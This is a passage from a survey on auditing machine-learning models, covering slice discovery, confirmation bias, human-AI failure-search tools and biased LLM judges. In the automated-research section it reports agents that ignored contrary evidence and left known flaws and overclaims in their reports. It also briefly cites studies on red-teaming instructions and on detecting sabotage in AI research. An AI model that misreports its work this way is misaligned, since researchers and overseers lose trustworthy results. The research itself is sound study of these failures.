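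*Understanding User Sensemaking in Machine Learning Fairness* (Gu, Yan and Rzeszotarski, 2021) compared tools for exploring a model's biases with tools that recommend answers. People who explored formed and tested many hypotheses. People given recommendations quickly got answers that satisfied them, but they saw less information. A slice discovery method resembles a recommendation tool because it selects what the user sees. In Johnson and colleagues' study, participants saw 20 photographs per group, and several wanted more. One asked to retrieve other images to check the description.

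### How rough the 51% is

The share of correct hypotheses depends heavily on which photographs the researchers used to test them. CLIP tends to favour clear, typical pictures of an object, which are easy for the model. The model found the broccoli in 88% of the photographs that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues therefore used CLIP to choose both samples, so that this effect would apply to each. They also tried two other comparisons:

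| How the researchers tested a hypothesis | All | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's matches against CLIP's typical photographs (main result) | 51% | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| CLIP's matches against all photographs of the object | 37% | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| Photographs that fit the description better than the plain phrase, against all photographs of the object | 68% | 89% | 67% | 48% |

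In a trial with five hypotheses, 75% of the photographs retrieved by the approach in the last row really matched, compared with 48% for the ordinary search. But the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was 30%, compared with 47% for the ordinary search, so the two searches found photographs of different difficulty. Domino came first and random misses last in all three comparisons, and coherence never predicted correctness. These findings are more certain than the overall share, which could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

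The study also required participants to give a hypothesis for every group. The instructions said that each group was meant to correspond to a real weakness, although some might be noisy, and asked participants to describe it as well as they could. People who were free to answer "no pattern" might have made fewer false claims. Investigator agents that are told in advance that a model has a hidden flaw may be similarly inclined to report something.

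All the participants were students, and they examined one image model on everyday objects. Johnson and colleagues point out that clinicians or content moderators, who know their own data well, might interpret groups differently. A shared property is also probably harder to notice in language model outputs, because a person can take in 20 photographs at a glance but has to read 20 conversations one after another.

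### Confirmation bias and positive testing

Confirmation bias affects both what evidence people look for and what they notice. Positive testing is the narrower habit of trying only cases that should fit one's hypothesis. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, distinguish positive testing, which people use to examine a candidate hypothesis, from confirmation bias, which leads them to protect one they already hold.

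The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated positive testing in 1960 with a number puzzle. He told participants that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sequences. After each one, he said whether it followed the rule. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" might try 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, and hear "yes" both times. But the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Trying 1-2-3 would have shown that the guess was too narrow, because that sequence breaks the guessed rule but follows the real one.

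Only 6 of the 29 participants got the rule right at their first announcement, although 21 found it eventually. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people whose first announcement was right had proposed, on average, 1.79 sequences that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it. The ratio was 0.24 for people whose first announcement was wrong.

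The same problem arises when someone tests a hypothesis about a model's failures. Suppose a reader notices several wrong answers about rivers and guesses that the model is bad at questions about rivers. The reader writes new questions, half of them about rivers that cross a border, and the model gets 40% wrong. At least four explanations fit this result:

| What the model is bad at | Error rate: rivers that cross a border | Other rivers | Mountains | History |
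|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| All geography | 40% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Everything | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Only rivers that cross a border | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Asking more river questions cannot distinguish between the explanations in the first three rows. The reader also needs to ask about mountains and history, where the model should mostly answer correctly if the hypothesis is right. River questions can reveal the explanation in the last row if the reader checks which ones the model got wrong. Positive testing can therefore show that a hypothesis is too broad, but it usually fails to show that one is too narrow.

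For this reason, the psychologists Klayman and Ha argued that positive testing is often sensible and not necessarily a bias. It does badly in Wason's puzzle because the true rule is much broader than most people's first guess. An auditor does not know whether the first guess is too broad or too narrow, so a good test needs both matching and non-matching cases.

Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *What Did My AI Learn?* (2022), studied how data scientists form and test such hypotheses. They used their four-step framework to design AIFinnity, a tool for analysing models that work with images and text, and asked ten data scientists to think aloud while using it to choose an image-captioning model. The tool's steps matched how the participants reasoned, and the participants discovered and checked a variety of behaviours. A think-aloud study can show how people reach conclusions, but it does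 not by itself measure what share of those conclusions are true.

Tools can encourage positive testing. Johnson and colleagues observe that most systems for collecting evidence about a hypothesis, including Cabrera's, favour examples similar to those that already support it. Someone investigating a model's failures on photographs of broccoli on pizza would mostly see more photographs of broccoli on pizza. These help show how the model does on such photographs, but not whether it does just as badly on broccoli in soup.

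### Other biases in reading a list of weak groups

Kliegr and colleagues review 20 cognitive biases that could distort how people interpret rules learned from data, such as "if a film came out in 2006 and is in English, its rating is good". Slice descriptions have much the same form, and three of the other biases seem especially relevant to them.

People give too little weight to sample size. In one experiment, participants judged whether a large or a small hospital would have more days on which over 60% of the babies born were boys. Only 22% correctly chose the small hospital, where chance has more effect. A reader may likewise take a group with 9 errors in 10 questions more seriously than one with 160 errors in 200, although the larger group is much stronger evidence of a weakness. Kliegr and colleagues recommend giving counts as well as percentages.

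People can also judge a specific description more likely than a general one that includes it. When participants read that a letter described snowy mountains and clean streets, about 75% thought the letter was more likely to have come from Switzerland than from Europe. Kliegr and colleagues expect the same effect to make analysts prefer detailed rules that few examples support.

Repetition makes a statement more believable. Readers may therefore mistake a list of overlapping slices, such as the five patterns involving long chains in the JANUS audit, for several independent findings when it repeats one. Kliegr and colleagues drew these expectations from general psychology and did not test them on people reading rules or slices.

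### Whether language models are less biased

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted Wason's puzzle to test positive testing in language models. They ran eight models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gave 11 settings. Each game started with three whole numbers and a hidden rule they followed. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3", any of which could be the hidden rule. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess, proposed a new triple and learned whether the triple followed the rule. There were 80 games per setting, and a game counted as solved if any of the model's guesses was right.

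In all 11 settings, most tests were positive, meaning they should pass if the current guess was right. The other 12% to 42% should fail if it was right. The share of games solved ranged from 6% for the smallest model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. "Think in opposites" tells the model to pick one property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. "Dual goal" asks for two rules, one for triples that fit and another for those that do not, and replaces the answers "yes" and "no" with two neutral labels. Averaging the results for individual models gives:

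| Models | Instruction | Games solved | Contradicting tests per fitting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning (6 settings) | None | 42% | 0.30 |
| | Think in opposites | 55% | 0.46 |
| | Dual goal | 57% | 0.65 |
| Without reasoning (5 settings) | None | 19% | 0.44 |
| | Think in opposites | 25% | 0.50 |
| | Dual goal | 13% | 0.46 |

The instructions clearly helped the models that reasoned step by step. The others had mixed results, and the dual goal made them slightly worse. Before any instruction, the settings without reasoning had the higher ratio of contradicting tests but solved far fewer games. A model must therefore draw the right conclusion from the answers as well as choose tests that could disprove its guess.

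Some of the improvement may have come from longer reasoning. Jhaveri and colleagues report length for five reasoning models, and four of them wrote more per turn when told to think in opposites. The exception, QwQ-32B, wrote less and its ratio barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37, but it still went from solving 50% of games to 59%. Neither longer answers nor a larger share of contradicting tests explains that gain.

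Training can make the habit last without the instruction. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on tests that the same models had proposed while thinking in opposites. Both then improved at a different puzzle, which involves placing objects on a machine to work out which ones switch it on, but less than models given the instruction directly. The smaller model also got better at correcting its own mistakes in mathematics. With up to five retries, each after being told its answer was wrong, it solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition, compared with 33% for the original version. The larger model's gains in mathematics were not statistically significant.

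These puzzles are simpler than an audit because every answer in them is exact, whereas an auditor has to estimate error rates from limited samples. The hidden rules were also generally broad, which makes positive testing especially misleading. The results show that language models can have the same habit as people, but they don't show how often it leads an auditing model to report a false failure.

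### A documented case from automated research

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, examined newer models on longer tasks. They gave 100 problems from published science to eight agents, each a different combination of a language model and the software that runs it. Each agent planned a study, searched the literature, wrote and ran code, reported its results and reviewed its own work. The researchers used another agent to check the logs, code, data and reports from all 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure.

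Fei and colleagues illustrate confirmation bias with a run by an agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agent generated artificial data on slipping, tested several classifiers on it and concluded that its hypothesis was refuted because none exceeded 85% accuracy. In its report, the agent called it plausible that the artificial data might be harder than real data, but then dismissed the possibility with three arguments that, according to Fei and colleagues, did not address it.

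The agent already had evidence for the objection, because classifiers had reached 100% accuracy on the same task with an earlier version of its data that had stronger slip signals. The low accuracy therefore seems to have come from how hard the agent made the data, not from a limit of the classifiers. An auditor would make a similar mistake by writing unusually hard questions about rivers and reporting that the model is bad at rivers.

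The researchers chose this single run as an illustration, and we cannot tell from its records why the agent dismissed the objection. But similar behaviour was common. In another run, an agent reported that a simple forecasting model had 22.4% lower error than a neural network. In its own review, it called the neural network almost certainly broken and the main finding therefore "uninterpretable". The agent neither fixed the network nor removed the claim from the abstract.

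The checking agent found that in 61% of runs the model acknowledged contrary evidence but left it out of its conclusions, and that in 82.5% it identified a serious flaw in its own work without correcting it. The checking agent's judgments agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a sample of 50 runs, with a kappa of 0.75 across all the patterns. The researchers are less confident in its judgments about self-review, including the 82.5% figure.

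Neither study compares language models with people on the same auditing task, so neither shows which is less biased. They do show that replacing a human reader with a language model does not remove the problem. Asking the model to criticise its own report may not help much, because agents in the research study often identified the flaw and then did nothing about it.

### Comparing the remedies

#### Looking for counterexamples

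Of the remedies considered here, telling people to consider contrary evidence has the most direct experimental support. Kliegr and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wolfe and Britt told some participants to look for evidence both for and against a claim. Of these participants, 27.5% showed myside bias, the tendency to favour evidence for one's own side, compared with 50% of the other participants. Other studies reduced confirmation bias by having people slow down or delay their final judgment, and teaching adolescents about such biases also helped in one study. Kliegr and colleagues caution that research on these remedies is limited and its results are mixed.

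None of these experiments involved groups of model failures. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should show users counterexamples to a hypothesis, but they did not test this. If the hypothesis is that the model misses broccoli on pizza, the most useful counterexamples would include photographs of pizza in which the model found the broccoli. Slice discovery methods tend to leave these out, so showing them would correct for the method's selection of examples as well as the user's bias. Photographs of missed broccoli in other dishes would show whether the description is too narrow.

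#### Several independent readers

Johnson and colleagues also suggest that a team could discuss different readings of the same group. Across the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot in their data, three readers produced 82 distinct hypotheses, or about two per group, while a single reader would have produced 40.

The auditor would still have to test these additional hypotheses, correcting for 82 tests instead of 40 and finding enough matching examples for each. Johnson and colleagues also do not report whether hypotheses were more often correct when all three readers agreed. Agreement might be misleading, since all the readers see the same selected failures and could draw the same false conclusion.

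Running one language model several times would be cheaper than recruiting several people, but the runs may share the same mistakes. Even different models may make some of the same mistakes. In Fei and colleagues' study, the ten most common kinds of failure for each of the eight combinations included the same four, among them exaggerated findings and tests that could hardly fail.

#### Fixing the hypothesis before testing it

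The main argument for this remedy is statistical. It stops the analyst from rewording a hypothesis until it passes. It does not improve the first guess, but it makes a wrong guess easier to detect. Johnson and colleagues' study used this remedy, and 66 of the 136 fixed hypotheses in its main comparison failed the check.

The analyst also has to define what counts as a match. Terms such as "small" and "far away" leave room to choose favourable examples later, so the study's instructions asked for descriptions that another person could apply to a new photograph. Even "people feeding a giraffe" needed further rules. The researchers required at least one person in the picture and food in either the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth, so people just standing near a giraffe did not count. They based these rules on the photographs the participant had marked, without seeing the model's error rate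 on the new ones. If they had known that rate, they could have changed the result by choosing whether to count the people standing nearby.

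## People searching for failures with a language model's help

A slice discovery method can only group examples that someone has already collected. If a dataset has no images of snow-covered stop signs, grouping its images won't reveal that the model misses them. A person can look beyond the dataset by writing new inputs or searching for new images, and several tools now use a language model to speed up this work.

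### Writing tests by hand

Before these tools, people wrote the tests themselves. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, organised this work with a method called CheckList. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are abilities that a language task requires, such as understanding negation or the order of events. The columns are three kinds of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with known answers.
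- An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as the city named in a complaint about an airline, and checks that the output stays the same.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a message, for example, should not make a model rate it as more positive.

With a template, a tester can write a sentence such as "I didn't love the food" once and have software create many tests by swapping in other verbs and nouns. Google's commercial sentiment model, which rates text as positive, negative or neutral, failed 76.4% of the tests built from this template.

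Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six people worked from their own ideas, six received CheckList's list of abilities, and six received the list and the templates. These are the averages per person:

| | Own ideas | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
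| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list accounts for most of the improvement. Templates produced about 40 times as many examples per test, but only slightly more bugs. A "bug" here is a test that revealed a problem its writer considered worth fixing, so two tests of the same weakness could count as two bugs.

### The shared loop

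*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, which uses a language model to write most of the tests. A person chooses a topic and supplies a few example tests. AdaTest puts about seven tests from the topic into a prompt for GPT-3, placing those that the target model failed or nearly failed towards the end, where they have the most influence. GPT-3 writes dozens of similar tests. AdaTest runs them on the target model and shows the most likely failures first. The person keeps the valid ones, which become examples for the next round.

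A search with AdaTest can start from tests that the model being tested passes. One participant wanted to find negative remarks that a sentiment model would rate as positive. The sentiment model gave "This is not good" a 0% chance of being positive. Over several rounds, AdaTest suggested "I didn't think the pizza was any good" (28%), a similar sentence about Thai escargot (60%), and finally "I didn't think the eggs were very good" (94%).

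*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) applies the same loop to images with a tool called AdaVision. The person types a topic such as "stop sign", and CLIP finds matching pictures in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images. The person marks some results as passed, failed or off-topic. AdaVision then combines the embeddings of up to three earlier images, favouring failures, and searches at a random point between that combination and the embedding of the topic's name. The next pictures therefore tend to resemble both the topic and the earlier failures. Two small classifiers trained on the person's labels move likely failures to the top of the list. Separately, GPT-3 suggests new topics.

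In AdaTest, the person could influence the suggestions only by choosing examples. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues added a text box for requests in ordinary language and called the result AdaTest++ (*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, 2023). They also watched six experts on algorithmic harm at work and turned the experts' strategies into reusable prompts. A participant used one of these prompts to request sentences that were recent news about female priests, and a sentiment model failed on two of the results.

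### How much the tools helped

Ribeiro and Lundberg asked ten experts to test a sentiment model and a text-completion model in eight-minute sessions. The experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. In another experiment, 24 people without a technical background found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with a tool that only showed the model's prediction while they typed. These participants always used the simpler tool first, so practice may explain part of the difference, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it accounts for at most a factor of 2.5.

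Gao and colleagues had 40 people test image models in two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, one with AdaVision and one with a plain CLIP search. Participants found close to twice as many failing images with AdaVision. Using it, 28 people found at least one bug, compared with 16 using the plain search, and 12 found two or more, compared with 1.

The plain version lacked the adaptive search, the automatic labels and the topic suggestions, so the study does not show which of these helped most. A separate test compared only the two kinds of search. For 12 broad topics, an author labelled the first 100 images from each, and the adaptive search again found more failures.

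In this study, a "bug" was a topic in which the participant had collected eight or ten failures, regardless of how many images the model got right. If a model fails on 5% of the images in a topic, a person who checks 200 of them will find about ten failures, enough to call the topic a bug. To learn whether a topic was a real failure category, Gao and colleagues had to measure its failure rate on new images, and they did this in a comparison with Domino.

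### AdaVision compared with Domino

The comparison covered six kinds of object: bananas, brooms, candles, lemons, sandals and wine bottles. For each, the researchers took the five topics with the most failures from one person's 20-minute AdaVision session, and five groups from Domino with automatic captions. They then searched LAION-5B for images that matched each description and labelled the first 50 that fitted, leaving out any that the AdaVision user had already seen. These are the average failure rates of two image classifiers, ViT-H/14 and the weaker ResNet-50:

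| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |
| Domino, captions from templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captions from a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| Object's name only | 1.3% | 15.7% |

The classifiers failed on AdaVision's topics between 2.2 and 3.9 times as often as on Domino's, which Gao and colleagues summarise as two to three times. This comparison used new images, so it is a stronger test than comparing the groups each method returned. The ResNet-50 result is notable because people had searched for AdaVision's topics using only ViT-H/14, whereas Domino analysed each classifier separately.

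But AdaVision had far more data to search. Domino could group only the 50 images per category in ImageNet's validation set, so its 25 clusters averaged two images each. ViT-H/14 also made only about six errors per category, so Domino had few errors to find. With the error weight of 10 that Domino's designers recommend, the groups contained no errors, and Gao and colleagues had to raise the weight to 40.

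The new test images came from the same collection that AdaVision had searched, which could also have favoured it. This probably explains little of the gap, because ViT-H/14 still failed on about 23% of images that the researchers gathered from Google for AdaVision's topics.

The other major difference is that a person had refined AdaVision's topics, while nobody had interpreted Domino's groups. About 62% of Domino's template captions and 33% of its other captions made no sense (for example, "a photo of skiing at sandal") or did not mention the object. Gao and colleagues left these out of the averages. When people described Domino's groups in Johnson and colleagues' study, most of their hypotheses were correct, so groups with poor captions may still be useful.

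The comparison shows that a person searching billions of images can find more severe failures than an automatic method working on a small validation set. It does not show how much of the advantage came from the person rather than the images. To separate the two, researchers could give Domino a large labelled sample from LAION-5B and have people describe the groups it finds.

A topic can also have a high failure rate without being important. AdaVision's topics included "banana on kitchen countertop", which many users might photograph, but also "sandal ornament in a tree". An author ran two of the six sessions, so the topics do not all come from independent users.

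### Why failures per minute is not a discovery rate

Rastogi and colleagues had six practitioners at a technology company use AdaTest++ for half an hour each. Three tested a sentiment model and the other three a question-answering bot based on GPT-3. Across both groups, participants found an average of 0.83 failures per minute. The tool's language model generated 80% of the failing tests for the sentiment model and 64% of those for the bot. Earlier studies had reported 0.2 to 0.5 failures per minute for CheckList and 0.6 to 2 for AdaTest, but participants in those studies started with a specific topic and some tests.

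Failures per minute is the rate at which a tester finds failing inputs, while the discovery rate is the share of failure categories the tester finds. Suppose a model has ten failure categories, and Ana and Ben each test it for half an hour. Ana finds 30 failures, all in the negation category. Ben finds 12, spread over four categories. Ana finds more failures per minute (1 versus 0.4), but Ben has the higher discovery rate (40% versus 10%).

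The number of failures is also weak evidence that a category is real if the successes are not recorded. Two AdaTest++ participants who suspected that the bot was bad at arithmetic did not save the questions it answered correctly, which Rastogi and colleagues describe as confirmation bias. Twenty wrong answers could come from 25 questions or from 500, and only the first would suggest a serious weakness.

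Steering a search towards known failures can narrow it. Suppose a model misses stop signs covered in snow or stickers. If the first few failures a person labels show snow, AdaVision will look for similar pictures and rank them highly. The person will quickly collect more snowy failures but may never notice the signs with stickers, which can stay too far down the list, and so learn about only one weakness.

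The tools offer some protection against this. Gao and colleagues told participants to change topics after eight or ten failures. AdaTest chooses its examples partly for variety. AdaVision's topic suggestions can lead people to other topics, but they build on topics that already have high failure rates, so they may stay close to what the person knows.

A narrow search can also turn up something new by accident. An AdaTest++ participant who was looking for one kind of failure noticed that the bot sometimes repeated the question as its answer, and opened a new topic for that failure. AdaVision participants were more likely to find several bugs with the full tool than with the plain search. The loop therefore does not always reduce variety, but one cannot tell from a count of failures when it does.

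### How starting topics affect coverage

The three people who tested the question-answering bot with AdaTest++ had no list of topics, and they began with their own experience. One saw a child's mathematics textbook nearby and wrote simple arithmetic questions. Another thought of their usual search engine queries and asked for the best restaurant in Seattle. Later, they took more ideas from the bot's surprising answers to tests the tool suggested.

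The three people testing the sentiment model for bias received a list of 13 topics, including age, religion and profession, and each picked from it instead of exploring openly. On average, they created fewer topics of their own, such as "Catholic" within religion, than the people testing the bot (3.3 against 5.6), but found more failures (27.6 against 19.6). The list probably encouraged them to search more deeply in fewer places, but the two groups also had different tasks and models, so the list may not explain the whole difference.

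The six participants created 27 topics in total, and only two overlapped. This suggests that each person found a small part of what there was to find. But the evidence is weak, because only three people tested each model, and people working on different tasks had little reason to create the same topics.

In the CheckList experiment, by contrast, giving people a list of abilities to test broadened their search. People without the list tested vocabulary, synonyms, typing errors and a few cases of who did what to whom, but none of them tested negation or the order of events. People with the list collectively covered every ability on it. Some of this difference arises because the researchers measured breadth by counting abilities from their own list, but participants who had the list also invented tests that the researchers had not considered.

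A list may help most when it reminds people of areas they would otherwise forget, but it may do the most harm when they treat it as complete. Letting people explore freely before showing them the list might combine the benefits of both, but neither study tested this.

The searcher's background also matters. In Ribeiro and Lundberg's study of people without technical training, half of the participants were progressive and half were conservative. They looked for acceptable political statements that an automatic filter would wrongly label as toxic. Reviewers who held the political view in question were about twice as likely to judge a statement acceptable if its writer held that view too. Participants pretending to hold the other side's views therefore reported more failures that people on that side did not consider failures.

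Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined the starting instructions on a larger scale in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods for finding harmful outputs and chose instructions from five real exercises. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. Another model followed them in 22,500 attempts to get harmful outputs from five target models.

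The most general and the most specific instructions succeeded more often than those in between. Success rates were higher for instructions with examples and lower for those that defined the harm. With only five original sets of instructions, the effect of examples or definitions is hard to separate from other differences between the sets. The experiment also measured how often attempts succeeded, not how many kinds of failure they covered. It still supports Feffer and colleagues' broader point that the person who writes the instructions influences the result even when a model does the searching.

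### People alone, models alone and the two together

GPT-3 supplied the suggestions in AdaTest and AdaVision, and the models tested with CheckList, AdaTest, AdaVision and AdaTest++ are about as old. Current models make far fewer simple errors with negation and are much better at writing tests, so the failure rates and speeds from these studies cannot predict what a person would find today.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with Gemini 2.5 models in which 71 students looked for failures in a shopping assistant, such as invented product details or unsafe advice. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI help, and about half worked alone first. One AI helper suggested tests, another flagged possible failures, and a third drafted the report.

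With help, the average share of a student's tests that produced a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and 35 found no failures either way.

With the model's help, individual students also tried more approaches on average (3.3 instead of 2.5), but tested for about as many failure types (2.6 instead of 2.4). As a group, the students had already covered every approach and failure type without help, so the suggestions spread existing ideas to more students but added no new categories. Six students said the suggestions had influenced or limited their own ideas, and one of them had started writing tests in a similar style.

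Part of the higher success rate may come from a change in how students judged their tests, because they decided for themselves whether a test had succeeded. The AI helper flagged a failure in 275 of 310 responses, far more than the 51 that students counted as successes. But students used the helper's failure category for 96% of the flagged responses and submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without changes. Park and colleagues did not have the responses checked by independent experts who didn't know which ones came from assisted sessions. They also did not test the AI helpers without students, so the experiment cannot show what the students contributed.

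Evidence on models working alone comes from other tasks. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that automated approaches beat manual ones on most of the same security challenges, although people sometimes did better when a challenge required creative reasoning. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), Shenoy, Zang and colleagues found that the best model alone fully identified 32% of the flaws planted in research projects, compared with 17% for people with AI help, though the difference could be due to chance.

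None of these experiments compared people alone, models alone and the two together on the same set of known failures. Such a comparison would show whether people find categories that models miss, or mainly find the same ones more slowly. According to *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 of 15 people who tested generative AI for harmful behaviour had high expectations of automated tools but did not rely on the ones available.

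## Finding failure categories in language model outputs

In Park and colleagues' experiment, students testing a shopping assistant could type anything and decided for themselves whether a reply was a failure. Researchers designed most slice discovery methods for a simpler case, in which a model sorts a fixed set of images into a few classes and every image has a correct label.

### What changes from image classification

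A language model accepts any text, so its failure rate in a category depends on who writes the questions. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe advice on 2% of the questions users ask about medication, and on 30% of the medication questions an auditor writes to make it fail. Both figures are correct, but only the first describes how often users will get unsafe advice.

Replies are also open-ended. Spotlight needs the loss on each example, and PlaneSpot needs the model's confidence in the correct class. A request for a summary has many good answers and no correct class, so a judge's score has to replace both the loss and the confidence. The same prompt can also produce different replies. If a model fails on a prompt one time in ten, sampling one reply will miss the failure 90% of the time, and sampling ten will still miss it 35% of the time.

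In a conversation, a failure may depend on something the user wrote several turns earlier. The auditor's next message depends on the model's last reply, so nobody can list all the inputs beforehand. A model may also repeat one misreading in every later reply, so counting failed conversations is safer than counting failed replies.

Some behaviours worth finding are not errors. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Grok-4 with nine other models and found that it addressed ambiguities in users' questions 20 percentage points more often. One prompt was a riddle about a carton of eggs, with a question about how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that there was no basket, answered several possible versions and asked for more context. Some users would find this helpful and others tiresome, so an auditor who finds such a pattern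 still has to decide whether it is a failure.

### How a strict judge creates a false slice

Suppose a model really fails on 10% of its replies in both English and Swahili. The judge catches every real failure, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the good English replies and 12% of the good Swahili ones. With 1,000 replies in each language, the results are:

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures, all flagged | 100 | 100 |
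| Good replies | 900 | 900 |
| Good replies wrongly flagged | 18 | 108 |
| Observed failure rate | 11.8% | 20.8% |

The model seems to fail almost twice as often in Swahili, but the whole 9-point gap comes from the judge's errors. If the judge missed a fifth of the real failures in both languages, the observed failure rates would be 9.8% and 18.8%, and the gap would still be 9 points.

Statistical tests will not reveal the mistake. A gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in a million, so the false slice would pass a permutation test and remain significant after a correction for multiple testing. It would also pass a check on held-out data if the same judge scored the new replies.

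The auditor can find the problem by having people label a random sample from each group. Among 200 replies per language, about 180 would be good, and the judge would have wrongly flagged about 4 of these in English and 22 in Swahili. The auditor can then correct the observed rate:

true failure rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of real failures caught − false alarm rate)

For Swahili, the corrected failure rate is (0.208 − 0.12) ÷ (1 − 0.12) = 10%. But a sample of 180 good replies gives only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate, from about 7% to 17%, so the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

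A judge's errors can also hide a real slice. If two groups had true failure rates of 10% and 20%, and the judge detected every failure in the first group but only half in the second, both groups would appear to fail 10% of the time.

Human judges can cause the same problem. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang et al., 2023) gives the example of comparing happy moments described by women and by men. Annotators who associate women with family life might see family more readily in the women's texts, and so report a difference that comes from their assumptions.

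### Why text embeddings group by subject

People mostly use text embeddings for search, so developers usually train embedding models to place texts with related content close together. Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", wanting a text that was itself stuck in a loop, such as a reply that repeats the same few French words. Ordinary embeddings instead returned a text about a loop.

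Failures can also follow a pattern that cuts across subjects. Suppose a model often fails to apply a condition that appears late in a question. A test has 500 questions each on history, sport, finance and medicine, and 50 of each 500 contain a late condition. The model gets 60% of those wrong and 10% of the others. It therefore makes 30 + 45 = 75 errors in every subject, an error rate of 15%. If the clusters follow the subjects, none stands out. Raising Domino's error weight would group the 300 errors together, but 180 of them are on questions without a late condition.

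Jiang and colleagues observed this tendency when they grouped 1,000 written solutions to school mathematics problems. Ordinary embeddings produced groups about time and speed, money, and counting objects. The researchers then instructed an embedding model that accepts instructions to group the solutions by reasoning style, but it still produced groups about time, money and objects.

Jiang and colleagues had more success with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal numbers as a much longer list in which only a few entries are above zero at a time. Each entry, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs. They passed the solutions through a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which of about 61,500 named features responded. Llama only reads the solutions, so they can come from a different model. They kept the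 500 features whose names were closest to "step by step reasoning" and grouped the solutions by those alone. Solutions in one group used words such as "first" and "then", while those in another linked their steps with "so" and "since".

The reasoning groups were less distinct than most of the subject groups. When a language model sorted the solutions using only the group descriptions, it put between 55% and 75% of each reasoning group's members back in their original group, compared with over 90% for two of the three subject groups. The researchers also had to decide beforehand to examine reasoning style, and the experiment did not look for errors.

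### Active slice discovery

An annotator may recognise a pattern that clustering misses. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (November 2025), Zhang and colleagues tested how few examples an annotator would need to label. Their method trains a simple classifier on Llama 3.1 8B's internal representations of a few examples that the annotator has marked as inside or outside a slice. It then selects an example for which the classifier's prediction is uncertain, the annotator labels it, and the cycle repeats.

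Zhang and colleagues tried this on online comments from a toxicity dataset, using existing human-defined slices based on identity, such as "female" and "christian", or reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad". On "disagree", a small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available labels (2%). A simpler classifier that used sparse autoencoder features reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels (8%). They report competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the labels, but two other combinations used 12% and 28% and were less accurate.

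Choosing uncertain examples worked better than choosing varied or random ones. Identity slices needed only a few hundred labels, probably because their members share vocabulary. Some reaction slices barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels.

The method assumes that someone has already defined the slice and that an annotator can recognise its members. The accuracy figure is the share of comments that the classifier correctly placed inside or outside the slice. Zhang and colleagues do not report what share of comments belonged to "disagree". If it was only 15%, a classifier that placed every comment outside the slice would be 85% accurate.

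The paper also does not report whether a toxicity model does worse on these slices, so the experiment measures neither a discovery rate nor a false discovery rate. The method may be most useful after someone has noticed a pattern and needs more examples to test it.

### ProbeLLM

ProbeLLM, which Huang and colleagues introduced in February 2026, generates new questions instead of searching a fixed set. It starts with benchmark questions that the target model gets wrong and grows two trees of new questions from them, each question based on an earlier one. In one tree, a language model with web search and Python writes questions on subjects unlike those already covered. In the other, the model makes small changes to a question, such as replacing a name, to see whether the failure recurs.

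ProbeLLM decides which question to build on next by calculating a score:

score = failures ÷ attempts + β × √(ln(parent's attempts) ÷ attempts)

Here "attempts" is the number of new questions ProbeLLM has tried along that branch, and "failures" is the number the model got wrong. Suppose question A has led to 6 failures in 10 attempts and question B to 1 failure in 2, and their shared parent has 12 attempts in total. With β at 0.5, A scores 0.85 and B scores 1.06, so ProbeLLM builds on B. A has the higher failure rate, but B has been tried too few times to rule out. With β at zero, ProbeLLM would build on A instead.

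#### Checking the answers
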